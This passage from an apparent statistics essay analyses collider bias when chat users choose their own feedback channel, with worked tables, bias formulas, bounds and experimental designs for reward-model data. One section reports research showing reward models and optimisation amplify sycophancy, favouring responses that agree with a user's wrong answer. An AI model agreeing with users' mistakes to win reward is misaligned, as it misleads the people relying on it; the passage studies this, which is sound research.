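Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can be trained on before its accuracy drops noticeably. Without using new raters, Wu flipped a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF and tested the resulting reward models on unaltered comparisons. For the smaller of two models, flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, flipping 20 percent by 2.5, and flipping 30 percent by 4.5. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, a drop of 17.4 points, only when Wu flipped half the labels, which removes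 all the information in them.

The arithmetic of random errors explains why accuracy barely moves at first. If a response truly wins a share p of its comparisons and a share e of the labels flip, it appears to win

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

A response that wins 75 percent of the time appears to win 70 percent after 10 percent of labels flip, and 60 percent after 30 percent flip. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it measures only which response is ahead, and the same response stays ahead. But the gap between the scores shrinks quickly, and flipping 30 percent of the labels removes almost two thirds of it. In Wu's experiments, the average gap halved with about 16 percent wrong labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

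Channel effects are unlikely to flip labels at random. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons conflicted mostly over responses of similar quality, where a small influence can change which response is preferred. Wu flipped the 30 percent of labels for which the two responses had the closest scores. The smaller model then reversed its preference on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent when Wu flipped the same number of labels at random.

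A company's own tests might reveal even less, because they usually use labels from the same channels as the training data, whereas Wu's test labels were free of the added errors. If the form penalises detailed responses in both the training and test labels, a model that has learned the penalty will predict the test labels better than one that has not.

### When both errors are present

The channel effect can now join the original example, in which experts approve of 40 percent of responses on the form and novices approve of 80 percent. Suppose that clicking raises approval by m percentage points for every combination of rater and response. If everyone used the same channel, detailed and short responses would still do equally well, so the target preference is zero. With m = 10, the engineers would see these totals:

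| Data | Short | Detailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 1,340 of 2,000 (67.0%) | 1,260 of 2,000 (63.0%) | −4.0 points |
| Forms | 280 of 600 (46.7%) | 760 of 1,400 (54.3%) | 7.6 points |
| Clicks | 1,060 of 1,400 (75.7%) | 500 of 600 (83.3%) | 7.6 points |

A model trained on the pooled ratings would wrongly learn that people dislike detail, and one that adjusted for the channel would wrongly learn that they like it.

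The pooled gap comes from the unequal use of clicks. Clicks make up 70 percent of ratings for short responses, which raises their approval by 0.7m, and 30 percent for detailed ones, which raises theirs by 0.3m, so the pooled gap (detailed minus short) is −0.4m. Within the clicks, both kinds of response gain m points, so the adjusted gap stays at 7.6 whatever the value of m.

The two errors are equal when 0.4m = 7.6, or m = 19. Adjusting does less harm than ignoring the channel only if clicking raises approval by more than that. In this example, the channel effect could hardly be larger, because at that value novices would already approve of 99 percent of the responses they clicked on.

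The largest difference Kern and colleagues found, 7.4 points, would give a pooled error of −3.0 points, much smaller than the 7.6-point error from adjusting. But their raters labelled tweets on different screen layouts. None of these experiments assigned people to a thumb or a written form under a chat response, so the engineers do not know their own m.

They would also need to know how strongly the hidden trait affects labels. If experts and novices differed by 20 points instead of 40, the error from adjusting would halve to 3.8 points, and the break-even value of m would fall to about 9.5. If the groups did not differ, adjusting would be correct for any m.

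They also cannot assume that the truth lies between the two estimates. It does in this example because the errors have opposite signs. If clicking made people 10 points harsher, the pooled gap would be +4.0 and the adjusted gap would still be +7.6. Both models would then learn to favour detailed responses, and their agreement would seem to confirm the result.

The comparison gets more complicated if the channel affects short and detailed responses differently. Suppose clicking raises approval of short responses by 10 points and doesn't change approval of detailed ones. Detailed responses would then trail by 10 points if everyone clicked and be level with short ones if everyone used the form. In the pooled data they trail by 7.0 points, which matches neither. After adjusting, they trail by 2.4 points among the clicks and lead by 7.6 among the forms, so both figures favor detailed responses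 by 7.6 points too much.

As the causal graph implied, when the response affects the choice of channel, the channel affects the label, and a hidden trait influences both channel and label, the target preference can't be recovered by ignoring the channel or by adjusting for it alone. The engineers could measure m by assigning channels at random, but they can't work it out from feedback that users gave through channels they chose themselves.

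## How large the bias can be

Without an experiment, the engineers have to judge whether ignoring the channel or adjusting for it produces the smaller error. Rubin, who favours adjusting for whatever precedes the treatment, and Pearl, who warns of colliders, disagree about the same comparison.

### The argument over seat belts

One of their examples concerns the effect of smoking on lung cancer, with seat-belt use among the variables measured beforehand. Pearl pointed out that wearing a seat belt may reflect a person's attitude to social norms, which could also affect whether they smoke, and their attitude to health and safety, which could also affect their risk of cancer. If the two attitudes are unrelated, this is the M-shaped path, and adjusting for seat-belt use creates a false association between smoking and cancer. Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*,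 recounts that he, Shrier and Sjölander each wrote to *Statistics in Medicine* to explain the problem.

Rubin thought the structure was rare, and compared it to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its point". In his blog post *Rubinism* (2009), the statistician Andrew Gelman also disagreed with Pearl, who had described indiscriminate conditioning as "a culturally-induced ritual that has survived, like the monarchy". Gelman has argued that social science contains almost no true zeros. If so, two attitudes of the same person are seldom completely unrelated.

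Ding and Miratrix put numbers on the dispute. They rescale every variable to have a standard deviation of 1, so that the strength of each arrow is a correlation. For a channel that people choose before they see the response, let a be the correlation between the first trait (say, expertise) and the response feature, b between that trait and the channel, c between the second trait (strictness) and the channel, and d between strictness and the label. If the feature has no effect on the label, a linear regression that adjusts for the channel gives it a coefficient of

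−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

The bias is −0.008 when all four correlations are 0.3, and −0.067 when they are 0.5. For yes-or-no variables that split evenly, a coefficient of 0.01 means one percentage point of approval, so these errors are 0.8 and 6.7 points. The bias is small because it is a product of four numbers below 1.

Bias from confounding is usually larger than collider bias. Suppose the channel also affects both the feature and the label, with strengths e and f. Ignoring the channel then gives an error of abf + cde + ef, where the last term multiplies only two strengths. With all six strengths at 0.2, the error is 0.056 if the engineers ignore the channel and −0.0017 if they adjust for it. Ding and Miratrix found that when all six strengths were equal, adjusting gave the smaller error over 74.9 percent of the possible range.

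Ding and Miratrix also doubt that pure M-shaped paths are common. In one published example, a mother's diabetes is the collider between her family's income and her genetic risk. They object that her genetic risk could affect the family's income, which would make the two causes related. In the seat-belt example, income and upbringing could influence both attitudes, and concern about health probably affects smoking directly. Either departure from the M shape tends to favour adjusting. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the later simulation studies, that M-bias may not be a serious problem unless the dependencies are strong and non-linear.

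So the engineers have fairly good reasons to agree with Rubin when the channel is chosen before the response. His advice doesn't cover a channel chosen after the response is read.

### When the response affects the channel

Ding and Miratrix's calculations rest on a general formula for a regression with two predictors, and it also covers this case. Write r(F,L) for the correlation between the feature and the label, and similarly for the other pairs. The coefficient on the feature after adjusting for the channel is

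(r(F,L) − r(C,L) × r(F,C)) / (1 − r(F,C)²)

Suppose that the feature affects the channel directly, with strength t, and has no effect on the label. Then r(F,L) is zero and r(F,C) is t. If the channel does not affect the label either, the two are correlated only because strictness influences both, so r(C,L) is cd. Substituting these values gives

−tcd / (1 − t²)

When the response drives the choice of channel, the bias is −0.030 if every correlation is 0.3 and −0.167 if every correlation is 0.5. These are 3.6 and 2.5 times the M-bias at the same strengths. The formula for M-bias is the same except that ab replaces t, because the feature is related to the channel only through the rater's expertise. Two correlations of 0.3 therefore give a correlation of 0.09 between the feature and the channel, instead of 0.3.

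In the worked example, t and c are both 0.4 and d is −0.41. The formula gives 0.078, or 7.6 points of approval after converting back from standard deviations, the same as the false preference in the table.

The engineers can read t off their logs, but c and d depend on a trait they have not measured. For a rough idea of c, the 15-point gap in comment writing from Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey can stand in for the example's 40-point gap in form use. With everything else unchanged, the false preference would be 2.9 points. (The survey asked whether people had ever written a comment, so it may not reflect how often they choose to.)

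The size of c also changes the break-even point, the channel effect above which adjusting does less harm than ignoring the channel. This point equals the trait's effect on channel use times the trait's effect on approval, divided by 1 − t². With the survey's gap, it is 0.15 × 40 / 0.84, or 7.1 points, down from 19 in the original example. That is close to the 7.4 points that Kern and colleagues found between screen layouts. If those two figures were typical of a chat product, adjusting would do about as much harm as ignoring the channel.

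### When satisfaction affects the channel

A user's satisfaction with a particular response explains nearly all of the label, while strictness explains only part of it. So when satisfaction drives the choice of channel, d is close to 1 and no longer reduces the bias. Let s be the correlation between satisfaction and the channel. If the feature also affects the channel directly, adjusting gives an error of about −ts / (1 − t²). Like the bias from ordinary confounding, this error depends on a product of two correlations.

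| Source of the error | Formula | All correlations 0.3 | All correlations 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting on an M-shaped path | −abcd / (1 − (ab)²) | −0.008 | −0.067 |
| Adjusting when the response and a trait drive the channel | −tcd / (1 − t²) | −0.030 | −0.167 |
| Adjusting when the response and satisfaction drive the channel | −ts / (1 − t²) | −0.099 | −0.333 |
| Failing to adjust for a common cause | ef | 0.090 | 0.250 |

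The first and last rows come from Ding and Miratrix, and the middle two follow from their general formula. The ordering agrees with earlier work by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. Banack and colleagues summarise his work as showing that collider bias can be about as large as confounding when the exposure and the outcome both affect the collider directly, and tends to be smaller when either is linked to it only through another variable.

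If only satisfaction affects the channel, the same formula gives the amount by which adjusting shrinks a real preference. If a feature has a true correlation of 0.3 with the label, and the label has a correlation of 0.5 with the channel, the adjusted coefficient is 0.23, so the reward model underestimates the preference by almost a quarter.

### Rare traits and uneven channels

The correlations do not show two things that affect the size of the bias. One is how common the trait is. Banack and colleagues note that if the trait is very rare, even strong relationships produce little bias, because the mix of raters can hardly change. If only 5 percent of the raters in the worked example were experts, and habits stayed the same, a regression that adjusts for the channel would give a false preference of 1.7 points, down from 7.6.

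However, a trait that is rare among users can still be common enough in one channel to matter. A model trained only on the forms would learn a false preference of 4.9 points. Experts use the form much more than novices do. They are 5 percent of the raters, but they write 21 percent of the forms about short responses and 9 percent of the forms about detailed ones. Among the clicks, the gap is only 0.7 points.

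The other is interaction, meaning that a response may change one group's choice of channel more than another's. The linear formula gives 6.5 points for the earlier pattern, in which experts use the form heavily only when the response is detailed, but this single figure doesn't show that the errors in the two channels run in opposite directions. Even M-bias can become substantial in such conditions. Banack and colleagues cite calculations by Flanders and Ye in which it was typically below 5 percent but reached 10 to 25 percent when the variables interacted or were very common.

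### A ceiling on the bias

Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derived an upper limit on the bias that does not depend on linear effects or on the number of hidden traits. They work with risk ratios, here the approval rate for detailed responses divided by the rate for short ones. In the worked example, the true ratio is 1, but the observed ratio is 54.3 / 46.7 = 1.16 in the forms and 73.3 / 65.7 = 1.12 in the clicks.

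Smith and VanderWeele prove that the observed ratio divided by the true one is at most

(R₁T₁ / (R₁ + T₁ − 1)) × (R₀T₀ / (R₀ + T₀ − 1))

where the subscript 1 refers to detailed responses and 0 to short ones. R is the approval rate of the most lenient kind of rater divided by that of the strictest. T measures how differently the kinds of rater are spread between the channel under analysis and the rest of the data.

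Banack and colleagues calculate this limit for a range of values. If all four numbers are 4, the bias could multiply the true ratio by up to 5.2. If R₁ and T₁ are 2 and the other two are 1, the limit is 1.3. If both Rs or both Ts equal 1, the limit is 1 and there is no bias.

Smith and VanderWeele define T by comparing the raters inside the channel with those outside it. Among ratings of detailed responses, T₁ is the largest factor by which any kind of rater is more common inside the channel than outside. Among ratings of short responses, T₀ is the largest factor by which any kind of rater is more common outside the channel than inside. Banack and colleagues describe T as the strength of the relationship between the trait and the collider, which an engineer might misread as how much more often experts use the form than novices do.

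For the forms in the worked example, the calculation runs as follows:

- Novices approve of 80 percent of responses and experts of 40 percent, so R₁ and R₀ are both 2.
- Among ratings of detailed responses, experts supplied 64.3 percent of the forms and 16.7 percent of the clicks, so T₁ is 3.86.
- Among ratings of short responses, novices supplied 64.3 percent of the clicks and 16.7 percent of the forms, so T₀ is also 3.86.
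- Each bracket is 2 × 3.86 / 4.86 = 1.59, and their product is 2.52.

The same steps give a limit of 1.96 for the clicks. (Using the ratio of experts' to novices' channel use for T would have given 2.14 in both cases.) The actual biases, 1.16 and 1.12, are far below the limits.

The limits are so loose because they allow for a worst case in which the form attracts lenient raters for detailed responses and strict raters for short ones. In the example, approval is lower on forms than on clicks for both kinds of response. Smith and VanderWeele show that one bracket is enough when selection pushes the approval rate in the same direction for both, which lowers the limits to 1.59 and 1.40. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* (Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2025) instead tightens the limit using the share of each kind of response that enters the channel.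 Those shares are 70 and 30 percent here, and they happen to give the same two limits. *SelectionBias* (Zetterstrom and Waernbaum, 2023) provides software that computes the original limit and a sharper version.

All these limits assume that the channel gives no further information about the label once we know the response and the trait. This assumption fails if the channel itself affects the label, so the engineers would have to rule out such an effect before relying on the limits. Zetterstrom and colleagues consider the assumption strong in many real applications.

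Engineers who cannot guess the four numbers can calculate how large they would need to be to explain away the whole result. If all four are equal and Q is the observed risk ratio, each must be at least √Q + √(Q − √Q). This is 1.37 for the forms and 1.30 for the clicks, and a trait with modest associations could reach those values. Smith and VanderWeele get a much higher threshold when they apply the formula to a study of Zika virus in pregnancy. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1 for microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. It missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, but a hidden factor would have needed ratios of 16.6 to account for the finding.

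The limit is therefore useful for ruling out bias as the sole explanation of very large effects. Most effects of a response's style on preferences are probably much closer to 1.16 than to 73, and the limit will rarely show whether bias alone could explain effects that small.

### What optimisation does to a small error

A false preference of a few points might seem harmless, since a reward model contains plenty of noise anyway. But a system trained on the scores can act on a small, consistent advantage thousands of times. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to

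original probability × e^(βr)

where r is the score and β is the strength of optimisation.

The forms in the worked example gave detailed responses a false advantage of 0.31. Suppose the original model writes detailed responses half the time, and the rest of the score has the same distribution for detailed and other responses. Each unit increase in β then multiplies the odds of a detailed response by e^0.31, or about 1.36. The share of detailed responses rises to 58 percent at β = 1, 82 percent at β = 5 and about 95 percent at β = 10.

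Shapira and colleagues tested whether small differences in reward scores predict behaviour. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model generate several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

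The experiment supports the amplification step, though not for collider bias specifically, because the researchers did not trace the tilts to anyone's choice of channel. It is fairly safe to infer that a tilt from collider bias would grow in the same way, since the training procedure uses only the scores, not their source. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses similar reasoning for errors from changes in a rater's state.

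This growth is not guaranteed. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the average and reverse the direction of the change. A real preference for brevity could also cancel the false one for detail. And if the original model almost never writes one kind of response, moderate optimisation has little to amplify. Still, the engineers can't dismiss a 3-point error just because it would barely affect the reward model's accuracy. They would need to know how strongly later training will optimise for the reward model's scores.

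## Testing for the bias and collecting data that avoid it

The engineers can check their logs to see whether collider bias is possible in their data, and they can measure it with a fairly small experiment. The log checks take little work, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Read the event log

Each label needs a record of when the response finished, when the user opened the feedback control, and which other controls were on the screen. The two times show whether the user chose the channel before or after the response appeared.

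The list of controls matters because users face a different choice when a form sits beside the thumbs than when it opens only after a click. Frik and colleagues found that eight of the 40 AI products they inspected had no feedback mechanism. The rest almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some put the controls in a menu, or showed them only when the user hovered over the response or held a finger on it. A missing thumbs-up may therefore mean there was no button to press. The engineers should record "not offered" separately from "not used", and compare channels only in sessions that offered both. Even then, some users will not have noticed the controls, like the 27 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who didn't know they could give feedback.

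Another useful check is what the label refers to. In the eBay user tests, people disagreed about whether the thumbs under a simple output were for rating that output or the whole feature. A label meant for the feature is weak evidence about the quality of the response above it.

Some logs lack the information these checks need. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets do not reliably include rater identifiers and often omit how tasks were routed to people. Engineers with such logs have to start recording this information and wait for new data.

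### Check whether the raters are balanced

If users chose the channel after reading the response, the next step is to compare the users who rated different kinds of response. When the platform assigns responses at random, users who see detailed responses should resemble those who see short ones. If the two groups are similar overall but differ within a channel, the path through the collider is open.

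In the worked example, experts are harder to please than novices, so a rater's past approval rate can stand in for expertise where nobody recorded it.

| Ratings | Experts, short | Experts, detailed | Mean past approval, short | Mean past approval, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Forms | 83% | 64% | 46.7% | 54.3% |
| Clicks | 36% | 17% | 65.7% | 73.3% |

In both channels, the gap in past approval is 7.6 points, the same as the false preference. The two match because the false preference comes entirely from detailed responses having a more lenient mix of raters, and past approval measures exactly that leniency. The check therefore both detects the bias and estimates its size, as long as leniency is a stable trait and the only one that matters.

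It also needs fewer labels than a direct test of the preference. About 80 forms for each kind of response would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the 19-point difference in the share of experts at the usual 5 percent significance level. Past approval works almost as well if each person has a long history of ratings. With only one past rating per person, the engineers would need about eight times as many forms.

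The past ratings have to come from responses that the platform chose, all judged through one channel. If they come from optional clicks, an easily pleased person who clicks only when annoyed will look strict. Past approval also doesn't capture how people react to the particular response, so it will understate the problem when people choose a channel based on how satisfied they are.

"All" in the table must include everyone who saw a response, even those who left no feedback. These users may have no past ratings, but the platform usually records their device, account age and how often they use the product. An imbalance in one of these traits causes bias only if the trait also affects labels.

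Random assignment is harder when users write their own prompts. The medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example would be over-represented among the raters of jargon even before anyone chose a feedback channel. The platform can avoid this by generating two responses to each prompt and showing one at random. When one response is detailed and the other short, chance alone then determines which one the user sees.

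The engineers should run the check separately in each channel, since one may be balanced when the other is not. Balance on a few recorded traits doesn't rule out an imbalance in an unrecorded one.

### Compare the estimates as probabilities

The engineers can now estimate the preference with and without adjusting for the channel. They should compare the two estimates as differences in approval, because estimates on the log-odds scale can differ even when neither is biased.

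Suppose a feature raises approval from 20 to 50 percent on the forms and from 50 to 80 percent among the clicks, and that responses with and without the feature are each split equally between the two channels. The odds of approval rise from 0.25 to 1 on the forms and from 1 to 4 among the clicks, so the odds ratio is 4 in each channel. In the pooled data, approval rises from 35 to 65 percent and the odds rise from 0.54 to 1.86, so the odds ratio is only 3.45. Statisticians call an odds ratio non-collapsible because pooling can change it in this way. A difference in probabilities is collapsible, and here it is 30 points in each channel and overall.

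In a reward model, the gap between the scores would be 1.39 within each channel and 1.24 in the pooled data. An engineer who saw the gap grow after adding a channel marker might conclude that the marker had removed a bias, even though there was none.

Cinelli and colleagues recommend averaging predictions, which avoids this problem. In the worked example, predicting approval for every record once as detailed and once as short gives an average difference of 7.6 points, compared with zero in the pooled data. Both estimates use the same labels, so their errors are not independent. Resampling the raters many times and recalculating both estimates each time gives a margin of error for the difference between them.

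A difference shows that the channel matters but not which estimate is right. The balance check helps to interpret it.

| Raters within each channel | Adjusted and pooled estimates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Similar | The choice of channel has little influence on this preference. |
| Balanced | Different | The channel itself changes labels, and adjusting should help. |
| Unbalanced | Different | Adjusting introduces collider bias. The channel may also change labels. |
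| Unbalanced | Similar | Both estimates may be wrong by a similar amount. |

The last row covers cases where both errors are in the same direction. In the worked example, the two errors would be equal if clicking made people 19 points harsher.

### Assign the channel at random

An experiment can resolve what remains uncertain from the logs. For a small share of responses, the platform replaces the usual buttons with either a thumb or a form, chosen at random, and requires an answer before the user continues. Neither the response nor the user's strictness can then affect the channel. Comparing the feedback on detailed and short responses separately for the assigned forms and the assigned clicks gives the target preference for each channel.

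To distinguish a gap of d from zero, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, each kind of response needs about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

ratings, where p is the average approval rate. With p at 0.60 and d at 0.076, this is about 650, or 1,300 for the two kinds together. A gap of 3 points would need about 4,200 of each. To find out whether the channel affects detailed and short responses differently by 7.6 points, the engineers would need about 1,300 ratings for each of the four combinations of channel and response.

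These numbers are small for a popular product, and requiring an answer keeps them small. The developers Nam and colleagues studied left about 200 thumbs ratings in nine weeks. At that rate, collecting 1,300 voluntary ratings from the same group would take more than a year.

The formula assumes that every rating is independent. A platform might prefer to give each user a single channel, so that the buttons don't change. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the comparison between channels would then need more ratings. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the engineers would need 1.9 times as many ratings. Taking only one rating from each person makes the correction unnecessary.

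No published study appears to have randomly assigned users of a chat assistant to a thumbs rating or a form and compared their verdicts on the same responses. The closest is *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), in which each participant used one of six interfaces to judge text summaries or colour-corrected photos. The interfaces included a slider for a single item, a choice between two items, and several ways of rating or ranking a longer list. Each combination of interface and task had 30 participants.

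People who used the single slider went through more rounds before they stopped, and those who had to produce a strict ranking ticked "I don't know" more often than those who could declare ties. But the study can't show whether the same item would have received a different label with a different interface. After the first four rounds, an algorithm used each person's answers to choose what to show next, so people with different interfaces soon saw different items. Ou and colleagues also analysed only 360 of 635 participants, who had to meet several criteria, including spending enough time on each round. If an interface affects how quickly people answer, that rule could have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

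### Separate who chooses from what the channel does

Survey researchers have long studied a very similar problem. Many surveys let people answer online, by phone or in person. The people who choose an interviewer may differ from those who choose a website (a selection effect), and the interviewer's presence may also change their answers (a measurement effect). If all respondents choose how to answer, researchers cannot separate the two effects using the survey alone.

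In *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-mode Surveys*, Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2010) solved this by adding a comparable group that had no choice of method. This group came from the Dutch part of the European Social Survey, which interviewed everyone in person. A parallel experiment let people choose between the three methods when an interviewer first contacted them.

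Their method carries over to feedback. Suppose the engineers leave the usual choice in place for most users and require a random group to use the form. The required group provides the approval rate that everyone would give on the form. The choice group provides the rate among people who choose the form, and the share who do. Subtraction then gives the rate that people who chose to click would have given on the form:

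(approval if everyone used the form − share choosing the form × approval among those who chose it) / share choosing to click

The table applies this to the version of the worked example in which clicking raises approval by 10 points.

| Quantity | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among those who chose the form | 46.7% | 54.3% |
| Approval among those who chose to click | 75.7% | 83.3% |
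| Share who chose the form | 30% | 70% |
| Approval when everyone must use the form | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Approval on the form among those who would have clicked | 65.7% | 73.3% |
| Measurement effect of clicking | +10.0 points | +10.0 points |

For short responses, the clicks are 29 points more favourable than the forms. By this method, 10 of those points come from clicking and the other 19 from who clicks. The engineers have to do this calculation separately for each kind of response, because the response affects which people choose each channel. The row for the required form also shows that approval is the same for short and detailed responses, which directly answers the engineers' main question.

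In the Dutch data, people said politics seemed less complicated when an interviewer was in the room than when they answered online or by phone, but the people who chose an interviewer found politics more complicated than the others did. The measurement effect and the selection effect worked in opposite directions, so a simple comparison of the methods would have hidden part of each. For interest in politics, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues found a measurement effect but no clear selection effect, and for whether people had voted they found neither.

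The samples have to be fairly large. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect equal to 5 percent of the scale would take about 2,300 people in total for the questions about interest and complexity, and almost 6,000 for the question about voting, which has a yes-or-no answer like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

They think the weakest part of their method is the assumption that both surveys reached comparable people. The response rate was about 7 percentage points lower in the experiment, although the two groups looked alike on characteristics such as age, education and household size. A platform can make the groups more comparable by assigning users at random, but they can still differ if some people abandon the required form.

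The method also estimates the effect of clicking only for people who choose to click. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) describes a design that can address this, which the statistician Gerta Rücker proposed in 1989. It first randomises people either to choose a treatment or to have one assigned, and then randomises the second group between the treatments. With a required-click group as well as a required-form group, the engineers could repeat the subtraction for people who choose the form, but they would have to recruit and interrupt a third group.

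### Other ways to collect the data

The engineers could ask the same person to judge a response through both channels, instead of comparing different people. The person's strictness then affects both labels equally, so the average difference between the labels measures the channel effect. The engineers should randomise the order of the channels, leave a few days between the two judgements, and hide the earlier answer.

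People also contradict themselves when the channel stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0 percent of the time, or 58.6 percent when they had first called their preference slight. The specialists in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* agreed with themselves on 78.3 to 93.3 percent of repeated pairs, but those repeats came within the same phase of the study. Some participants therefore need to use the same channel twice, so that researchers can measure how much disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. Collecting all these judgments at least doubles the work for each response.

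Small studies have used this kind of design to evaluate feedback tools. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 20 people used both ChatGPT's normal interface and one that guided them through giving feedback, in random order. It measured how relevant, specific and clear their feedback was, but not whether they approved of the same response through both interfaces.

An easier change is to let users pick a feedback channel before the response appears. The same issue arises in medical trials that let patients select the outcome that matters most to them. *A comparison of approaches to incorporate patient-selected and patient-ranked outcomes* (2025) explains that the choice must be independent of the treatment, which is guaranteed if patients make it before randomisation and cannot change it. If patients could choose later, their response to the treatment might influence their choice.

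In the worked example, suppose 30 percent of novices and 70 percent of experts choose the form in advance. Experts then write 70 percent of the forms about both kinds of response, approval is 52 percent for both, and the false preference disappears. Choosing in advance stops the response from affecting the choice of channel, but that choice still depends on the rater, so the forms still over-represent experts' tastes. Raters also have to choose before they know whether they have anything to write, so many may leave the form blank. If the response affects who leaves it blank, the bias returns.

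None of these designs reaches the people who never give feedback unless the platform requires an answer. The alternative is to draw a random sample of unrated responses and pay the users who saw them to rate them. Overall approval is then

share rated × approval among those who volunteered + share unrated × approval in the follow-up

In Nam and colleagues' study, users rated only 0.6 percent of turns. If 80 percent of voluntary ratings and 60 percent of follow-up ratings were positive, overall approval would be 60.1 percent. At that rate, the voluntary ratings hardly affect the estimate, however many the company has. The engineers would need to make the calculation separately for responses with and without the feature, and collect follow-up ratings through the same channel as the voluntary ones. Otherwise, a difference between silent users and others could be due to the channel.

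Following up with users costs money, and they may not remember what they thought of a response from last week. Paying annotators to rate the same conversations would be easier, but it would measure the annotators' preferences instead of the users'.

### Refusal and unnatural answers

People can refuse a required form by closing the window. If strict users are more likely to refuse, and detailed responses make refusal more likely, then finishing the form is a new collider. The engineers should count everyone who saw the form and compare how often people refused it for each kind of response.

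Keeping refusals rare limits the possible error. If 5 percent of people refuse for each kind of response, the gap in the whole group is within 5 percentage points of 0.95 times the observed gap. For the error to be that large, all the people who refused would have to approve of one kind of response and disapprove of the other, so the real error is probably much smaller. At 30 percent refusal, the error could reach 30 points by the same calculation, which makes the experiment much less useful.

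*A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) offers a way to use the data when many people decline their assigned option. The experimenter asks everyone which option they prefer, assigns the options at random, and gives those who decline their favourite. Suppose a group of users all say they prefer thumbs. Approval is 72 percent among those assigned a thumb and 64 percent among those assigned a form, but only 80 percent of those assigned a form accept it. People who would decline the form use a thumb whichever channel they are assigned, so they contribute nothing to the 8-point difference. Dividing that difference by 0.80 gives a channel effect of 10 points among people who would accept the form.

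That figure covers only people willing to use a channel they did not prefer. It is also valid only if the request doesn't affect anyone's verdict. Someone annoyed at being shown a form might decline it and then click thumbs-down on a response they would otherwise have liked.

A more basic objection is that people answer differently when an answer is required. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. An unusual pop-up could encourage this. The engineers can test for it by also randomising what users are told about how their feedback will be used. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) used a similar design, varying both the feedback mechanism and whether people were told that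 their feedback would update the system.

Some people who must answer will have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that such people often answer anyway. They recommend repeating some items, varying the wording and randomising the order to see which judgements stay the same. Answers given at random would make real preferences look weaker, as randomly flipped labels do.

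Dropping inconsistent raters also changes whose preferences count. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Adding a "don't know" button is less drastic, though its use may depend on both the rater and the response. The engineers can treat "don't know" answers as refusals and apply the same limit.

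Required answers would be more natural if the company interrupted each user only once and kept the usual wording and layout. They will still differ somewhat from volunteered answers, and whether that matters depends on what the company wants to measure. If it wants to know what all its users think of a response, required answers from a random sample are better evidence than volunteered ones, even if the interruption slightly irritates people.

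## Correcting data already collected

The engineers may have several years of labels from users who chose their own channels, and discarding them would be expensive. Statistical corrections might make these labels usable, but a correction removes collider bias only if it closes the path from the response through the channel and the rater's trait to the label. Several published methods correct a different kind of selection and leave that path open.

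### Adjust for the channel and the trait together

Conditioning on the channel opens the path through strictness, and conditioning on strictness closes it again. If the logs record the trait, the correction takes three steps:

1. Separate the labels by channel, kind of rater and kind of response.
2. Within one channel, calculate the approval rate for each kind of rater and response.
3. Average over the kinds of rater, using their shares of the intended population.

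In the worked example, novices who used the form approved of 80 percent of responses and experts who used it approved of 40 percent, whatever the length. Half of the population are experts, so the average is 60 percent for both short and detailed responses, and the false gap disappears. The last step has to use population shares, because weighting by each group's share of the forms would bring back the 7.6-point gap.

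The same procedure works when the channel itself affects approval. If clicking raises approval by 10 points, the corrected rates for both short and long responses are 60 percent on the form and 70 percent by click. Adjusting for expertise alone would not be enough, because short responses attract more clicks and would therefore lead by 4 points among both novices and experts.

The engineers can build this into a reward model by adding the trait and the channel as inputs. To score a new response, they fix the channel, predict approval for each kind of rater, and average the predictions. This also works for comparisons in which experts and novices have different tastes. If 70 percent of experts and 30 percent of novices choose the detailed response, the average is the correct 50 percent in both channels.

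This correction depends on how well the logs measure the trait. Suppose the engineers infer expertise from users' profiles and are right for 80 percent of experts and 80 percent of novices. Adjusting for the inferred expertise reduces the false gap only from 7.6 points to 6.4. Each inferred group still contains both experts and novices, and its true share of experts still differs between short and detailed responses. Even if the engineers are right 95 percent of the time, a false gap of 2.8 points remains.

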